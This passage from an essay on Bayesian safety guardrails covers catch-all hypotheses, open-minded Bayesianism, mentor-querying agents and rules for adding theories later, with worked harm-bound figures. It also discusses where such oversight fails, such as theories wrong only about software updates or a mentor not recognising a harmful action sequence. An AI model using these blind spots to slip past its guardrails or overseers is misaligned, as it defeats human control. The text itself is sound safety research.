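The bet works this quickly only because somebody thought of a shared cause. A bettor could instead assume only that the four outcomes have some fixed frequencies and estimate them from past trials. This would lose about 10 nats during learning, so the bet would need roughly 800 trials. A bettor could also divide the first dollar among all computer programs, in proportion to their prior weights. If the right program is 100 bits long, it gets 2^−100 of a dollar, and the bet needs about 4,200 trials. But if the class under test contains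 all those programs, none of them can serve as a rival from outside it.

### What no test can detect

If a theory gives everything observed so far the same probability as the truth does, no test on those observations can tell the two apart. An alarm with at most a 1% chance of sounding when the theory is true then also has at most a 1% chance of sounding when it is false. For example, a theory that is perfect in normal operation but wrong about software updates passes every test until the first update. A theory that perfectly predicts a faulty log also passes, even if it is wrong about the events the log is supposed to record.

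Other errors become visible only when the harm happens. Suppose a theory gives each action a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, but the real chance is one in a thousand. Each action that passes without a catastrophe is slight evidence for the theory's lower figure. A bettor who knows the real chance loses about 0.1% of their money on each of these actions and multiplies what is left by 1,000 when a catastrophe happens, so the alarm goes off only after the harm is done.

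If a third safeguard backs up the first two, seeing those two fail together can sometimes reveal a shared cause before all three fail. This doesn't always work, because three safeguards can fail together too often even when every pair looks independent.

A designer can also test how much the harm estimate depends on an assumption, without observing any failures. Jewson describes this as sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes the model slightly and sees whether the conclusions change much. In the safeguard example, a correlation of 0.01 between the failures would raise the estimated probability of joint failure from 0.01% to about 0.02%. The low estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that the failures are independent, although this doesn't show that they are correlated. As with the bet, someone has to think of varying that assumption.

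The philosopher Abner Shimony, in *Vindication*, accepts that a scientific picture could contain deep errors that survive strenuous testing. He still considers it rational to commit to a picture that has passed such tests, because human beings can't have a stronger justification. That attitude is reasonable in science, where errors can be corrected later, but a guardrail's first error may cause harm that can't be undone.

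### Reserving probability for an unlisted theory

Another proposal is to give some prior weight to a catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that every listed theory is false. The system then no longer assumes from the start that one of the listed theories is true.

The idea comes from Shimony's work on scientific inference. His central principle, the tempering condition, is that every seriously proposed hypothesis should get enough prior probability to have a chance of being accepted after an investigation. The catch-all stands for every hypothesis that nobody has seriously proposed yet. According to Wenmackers and Romeijn, Shimony suggested in 1970 that it should have no numerical weight.

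The main difficulty is that the catch-all has no likelihood. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and "something else is true" doesn't predict anything in particular. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon considers this likelihood totally intractable because the catch-all includes discoveries nobody has made yet, so estimating its likelihood would mean trying "to guess the future history of science."

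The inspector's five positive tests show how much depends on this number. Suppose she gives the catch-all a prior weight of 1% and splits the rest equally between her two theories.

| Assumed probability of five positives under the catch-all | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 1/32 (all possible results equally likely) | 66% |
| One in a million | 0.006% |

The data are the same in every row, and without a further assumption about the likelihood, they can't raise or lower the catch-all's weight. Gelman and Shalizi also warn that adding a "none of the above" hypothesis would generally change the posterior substantially, even with a known likelihood.

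A designer could choose a likelihood for the catch-all, but that turns it into one more theory, which may also be false. If the catch-all assigns equal probability to all four outcomes in the safeguard example, it predicts so badly that ten trials typically reduce its weight relative to the closest theory by a factor of more than 300,000. The catch-all then has almost no weight left, even though every listed theory is false.

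### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that the catch-all has no definite likelihood and work out what a Bayesian can still calculate. Their approach, which they call open-minded Bayesianism, has two basic versions. The "vocal" version writes the catch-all's prior and likelihood as unknown symbols, which then appear in every posterior. The "silent" version leaves the catch-all out and makes every probability conditional on the truth being among the listed theories. Both versions give the same probability ratios between listed theories. After the five tests, for example, a careless kitchen is about three million times as probable as a careful one.

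When somebody proposes a new theory, the system takes it out of the catch-all, gives it a prior weight and calculates how well it would have predicted the old data. The ratios between the older theories' probabilities stay the same. The theory that the strips are contaminated predicts five positives with certainty, so with equal priors it is now 3,125 times as probable as the careless-kitchen theory. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend a hybrid that is silent in normal use and vocal when a new theory arrives.

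They acknowledge that the system's beliefs are then conditional on one of its theories being true. That is enough for scientists who have to choose between two theories because, as Salmon points out, the catch-all drops out of the ratio between them, so its likelihood doesn't matter. But it doesn't drop out of a harm estimate. A guardrail has to compare the probability of harm with a fixed limit, and an estimate of "below 1% if one of these theories is true" doesn't give that probability.

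### A catch-all inside a guardrail

A guardrail also needs a probability of harm under the catch-all. If the designer assumes that harm is certain, a guardrail using the plausible-set rule blocks everything forever, because no data can remove the catch-all. The same happened with the hypothesis that anything can happen. If the designer assumes that the catch-all predicts no harm, the catch-all never raises the bound, so it adds no protection.

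Averaging doesn't help much. If the catch-all has 5% of the weight and counts as certain harm, the average probability of harm is at least 5% for every action, so a guardrail with a 1% limit still rejects them all. At a weight of 0.5%, the catch-all adds about half a percentage point to the estimate for any action that is safe under the listed theories. This is roughly the same as lowering the limit from 1% to 0.5%, and it doesn't help separate dangerous actions from safe ones. A designer could count the catch-all as harmful only for actions unlike any the system has tried, but this requires a measure of similarity, which is itself a partial theory of where harm can arise.

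A more practical option is to leave the catch-all out of the harm estimate and have the guardrail abstain when a test rejects the whole class. The bets described above keep the chance of a false alarm below 1% over the system's lifetime. But a class that is false in some harmless detail will also set off the alarm eventually, if a bettor can exploit the error. If the bettor gains an average of a millionth of a nat per observation, the alarm goes off after about 4.6 million observations. The bets should therefore be on predictions that matter for harm. Somebody also has to decide what happens after the alarm, since a system can't always stop safely in the middle of a task.

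The system could also ask a human. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses its own models to decide when to ask its mentor. If the true models are in its classes, the probability of asking falls toward zero. But if the true model is missing, the agent may become confident in a false one and stop asking while it still needs help, so a separate test of the model class should also be able to trigger a question.

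Letting the mentor choose the action is safer than asking the mentor to approve the agent's choice, because, as Cohen and Hutter warn, a mentor may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to a critical failure. This is true even of a mentor who would never stumble into such a complex sequence alone.

### Adding theories later

Once a test has failed, the obvious remedy is to add a better theory. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, ask whether the system will learn the truth if somebody eventually proposes it. It will if the number of new theories has a finite limit, because after the last addition the system is an ordinary Bayesian whose class of theories contains the truth.

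If new theories keep arriving, the system can fail to learn the truth even after somebody has added it. Suppose a coin is fair and the class already contains the fair-coin theory. From time to time, somebody proposes a theory that fits all the past tosses perfectly but gets the next one wrong. After 100 tosses, the fair-coin theory has a likelihood of 2^−100, while the new theory has a likelihood of 1. Even if the new theory has only a millionth of the true theory's prior weight, its posterior is about 10^24 times as high. The true theory then drops out of any practical plausible set. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that such additions can spoil the forecasts forever, even if each new theory gets only half the prior weight of the one before.

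The proof of the harm bound fails here because it requires m, the average forecast of the class, to be a probability distribution. If someone can add a perfect theory for whichever sequence occurs, after seeing it, the probabilities that these theories give to their own sequences can add up to far more than one. Ville's inequality then no longer limits the chance that the true theory's posterior weight falls very low.

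Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is a "forward-looking" rule. It gives a new theory the same likelihood on earlier data as the system's own past forecasts. The theory therefore gains nothing from fitting old data, and its posterior on arrival equals the share of the prior that the system gives it from a limited reserve. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, once somebody has proposed the true theory, the system's forecasts of the next observation converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Whether the same holds for events further ahead is an open question.

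The forward-looking rule also rescues the sequential harm bound. Each newcomer that takes a share p of the posterior multiplies the weight of every older theory by 1 − p. Suppose the true theory arrives with a share w, and the shares of all later newcomers add up to at most s, which is below 1. Apart from these reductions, the inverse of the true theory's posterior still doesn't rise in expectation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory therefore stays in the plausible set from its arrival onward if

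α < δ · w · (1 − s).

For w = 1%, s = 50% and δ = 5%, α must be below 0.00025. The guarantee does not cover anything that happened before the true theory arrived.

The drawback of this rule is that a good new theory gets no credit for explaining old data. If the inspector gives the contaminated-strip theory a 1% share, she needs three more positive tests before it overtakes the careless-kitchen theory. A guardrail that uses the worst case can respond to a new theory before more data arrive. In the safeguard example, if the designer adds the correct shared-cause theory with a 1% share, it immediately enters a plausible set with α = 0.0001, and the harm bound rises to at least 0.5%.

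A false new theory can block useful actions just as quickly, so somebody has to decide which proposals deserve a share of the probability. Shimony's standard for a serious proposal is deliberately loose. It favours hypotheses that people propose in circumstances that have produced good guesses before. Sterkenburg and de Heide, like Wenmackers and Romeijn, leave open when a system should accept a new theory.

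The weight reserved for new theories also runs out. With α = 0.0001, δ = 5% and half of the total weight reserved, each new theory needs about 0.4% of the total for the guarantee to cover it if it is true, so the reserve has room for only about 125 new theories over the system's lifetime. A lower α would make room for more, but it would also keep false theories in the plausible set for longer.
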